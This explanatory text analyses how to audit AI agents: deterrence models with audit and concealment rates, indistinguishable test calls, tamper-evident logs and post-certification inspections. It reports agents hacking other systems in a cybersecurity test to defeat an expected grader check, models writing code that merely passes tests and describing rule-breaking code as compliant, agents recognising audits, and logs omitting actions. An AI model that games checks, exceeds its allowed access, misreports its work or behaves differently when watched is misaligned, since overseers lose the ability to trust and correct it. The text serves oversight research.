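To deter a violation, the chance of an audit must be at least the agent's net gain from the violation divided by the product of the penalty and the probability that an audit detects the violation despite any concealment. If a violation is worth 10 points to the agent, the penalty is 1,000 points, and an audit always detects an unconcealed violation, auditing 1% of actions is enough. If the agent can give up 2 points to conceal the violation and lower the detection probability to 0.4, its net gain is 8 points and the required audit rate rises to 8/(0.4 × 1,000), or 2%.

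If the agent can give up 9 points to erase all the evidence, it still gains 1 point and no audit will find anything. No penalty or amount of auditing then deters every agent. Gans and Holden's remedies for this case are better evidence, fewer ways to conceal the violation, a greater loss of points from concealing it, or a smaller gain from the violation. One way to reduce the gain is to give credit for stopping. Without that credit, an agent that stops on a task with no permitted solution earns nothing. If the worst penalty is losing the reward, an unauthorised attempt that takes no points to make is then never worse for the agent than stopping.

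Stronger auditing can catch a smaller share of the agents that violate the rules, because those that still do so hide their violations better. If an agent can spend resources to find out when an audit is coming, there is also a minimum audit rate that raising the penalty cannot lower.

Gans and Holden apply the model to the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure during a cybersecurity test. Many of the agents had already obtained the answers without authorisation. They expected a check on how they had obtained them and kept attacking other systems to find a way to defeat it, although OpenAI's grader performed no such check. According to Gans and Holden, the evidence of the main violation survived, but the other two conditions failed. The agents expected at worst to lose credit for the task, and OpenAI had fixed the grader in advance, so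 the agents had reason to learn about it.

The model assumes that a penalty changes what the agent prefers, but Gans and Holden acknowledge that a nominal penalty may not. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tested this on programming tasks in which an AI model could cheat by writing code that merely passed the tests. In the registered experiment, a stated threat of review deterred only one of the AI models, while a single sentence stating the rule deterred all of them. Reports from the cheating models were also unreliable, since 22% described rule-breaking code as compliant. For models like these, a clear instruction seems a better first step than a threat, though results from programming tasks may not apply to agents that handle customers.

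### What an auditor can change

Singh (2026) proves in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that no test can bound a system's later conduct if the system acts normally until it is certified and nobody observes it afterwards. The auditor has to change the conditions of the audit instead.

The lottery draw in the sample audit already keeps the selection secret from the operator, so the sample still represents the uninspected agents. The agents must also be unable to infer the selection, for example from an unfamiliar test account. Keeping the draw secret does not prevent agents from recognizing a test by its script.

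Making inspections indistinguishable from ordinary use addresses r directly. An agent that cannot tell an inspector from a customer must treat both alike, so s depends only on how good the test is. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* uses an economic model to identify two benefits of hiding from an AI system whether a task is real. A misaligned system will sometimes reveal itself in a test, and the uncertainty can also make it behave well when the task is real.

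A short calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose an agent faces T tests and then one real task, cannot tell them apart, and misbehaves in each with probability x. The chance that it passes every test and then misbehaves in the real task is

(1 − x)^T × x

The worst value of x is 1/(T + 1), which makes the chance 25% with one test, 3.9% with nine, and 0.6% with 59.

The auditor could place test calls through the ordinary customer line, using accounts that look like any other, or judge real conversations drawn at random from the log. The agents in the logged conversations had no inspection to recognise, but few of the callers will have tried the tricks that make an agent leak, so it makes sense to do both.

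Logged conversations are good evidence only if neither the agent nor the operator can alter the record. In an example from *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), an agent's own log contains three of the four emails recorded by the mail gateway. An auditor who read only the agent's log could not tell whether the agent had behaved well or the log had omitted a violation.

Current AI agent software can produce misleading records even when nobody is hiding anything. *Hearsay* (2026) examined the frameworks that run AI agents and found none whose record a reader can check. Of 365 unaltered records, 33 would have misled a reader. Nearly all of those came from a program called SWE-agent, which left out tool calls in 19 of 28 runs with one company's model. A cryptographic chain that links each entry to the one before exposes later edits, but it cannot show that an entry was true when the software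 wrote it.

The remedy is a record made by a separate system. The customer database could log every address it releases and whether the caller had passed the identity check. The agents would not have permission to write to that log. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise advises organisations that deploy agents to protect their logs and make tampering evident. Such a record meets Gans and Holden's first condition, and it lets the auditor check every release instead of a sample.

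Inspections after certification can catch agents that begin to fail once they have passed. Suppose 5% of the agents start leaking the day after the certificate is issued, and the auditor inspects ten random agents a day. The chance of catching at least one within a week is 97% if the agents do not recognise the inspections, but only 30% if they recognise nine in ten inspections. Later inspections therefore need the same disguise as the original audit. The auditor should also keep the power to withdraw the certificate. The auditor should never reveal that inspections have ended, because in von Stengel's model the operator can then cheat without risk.
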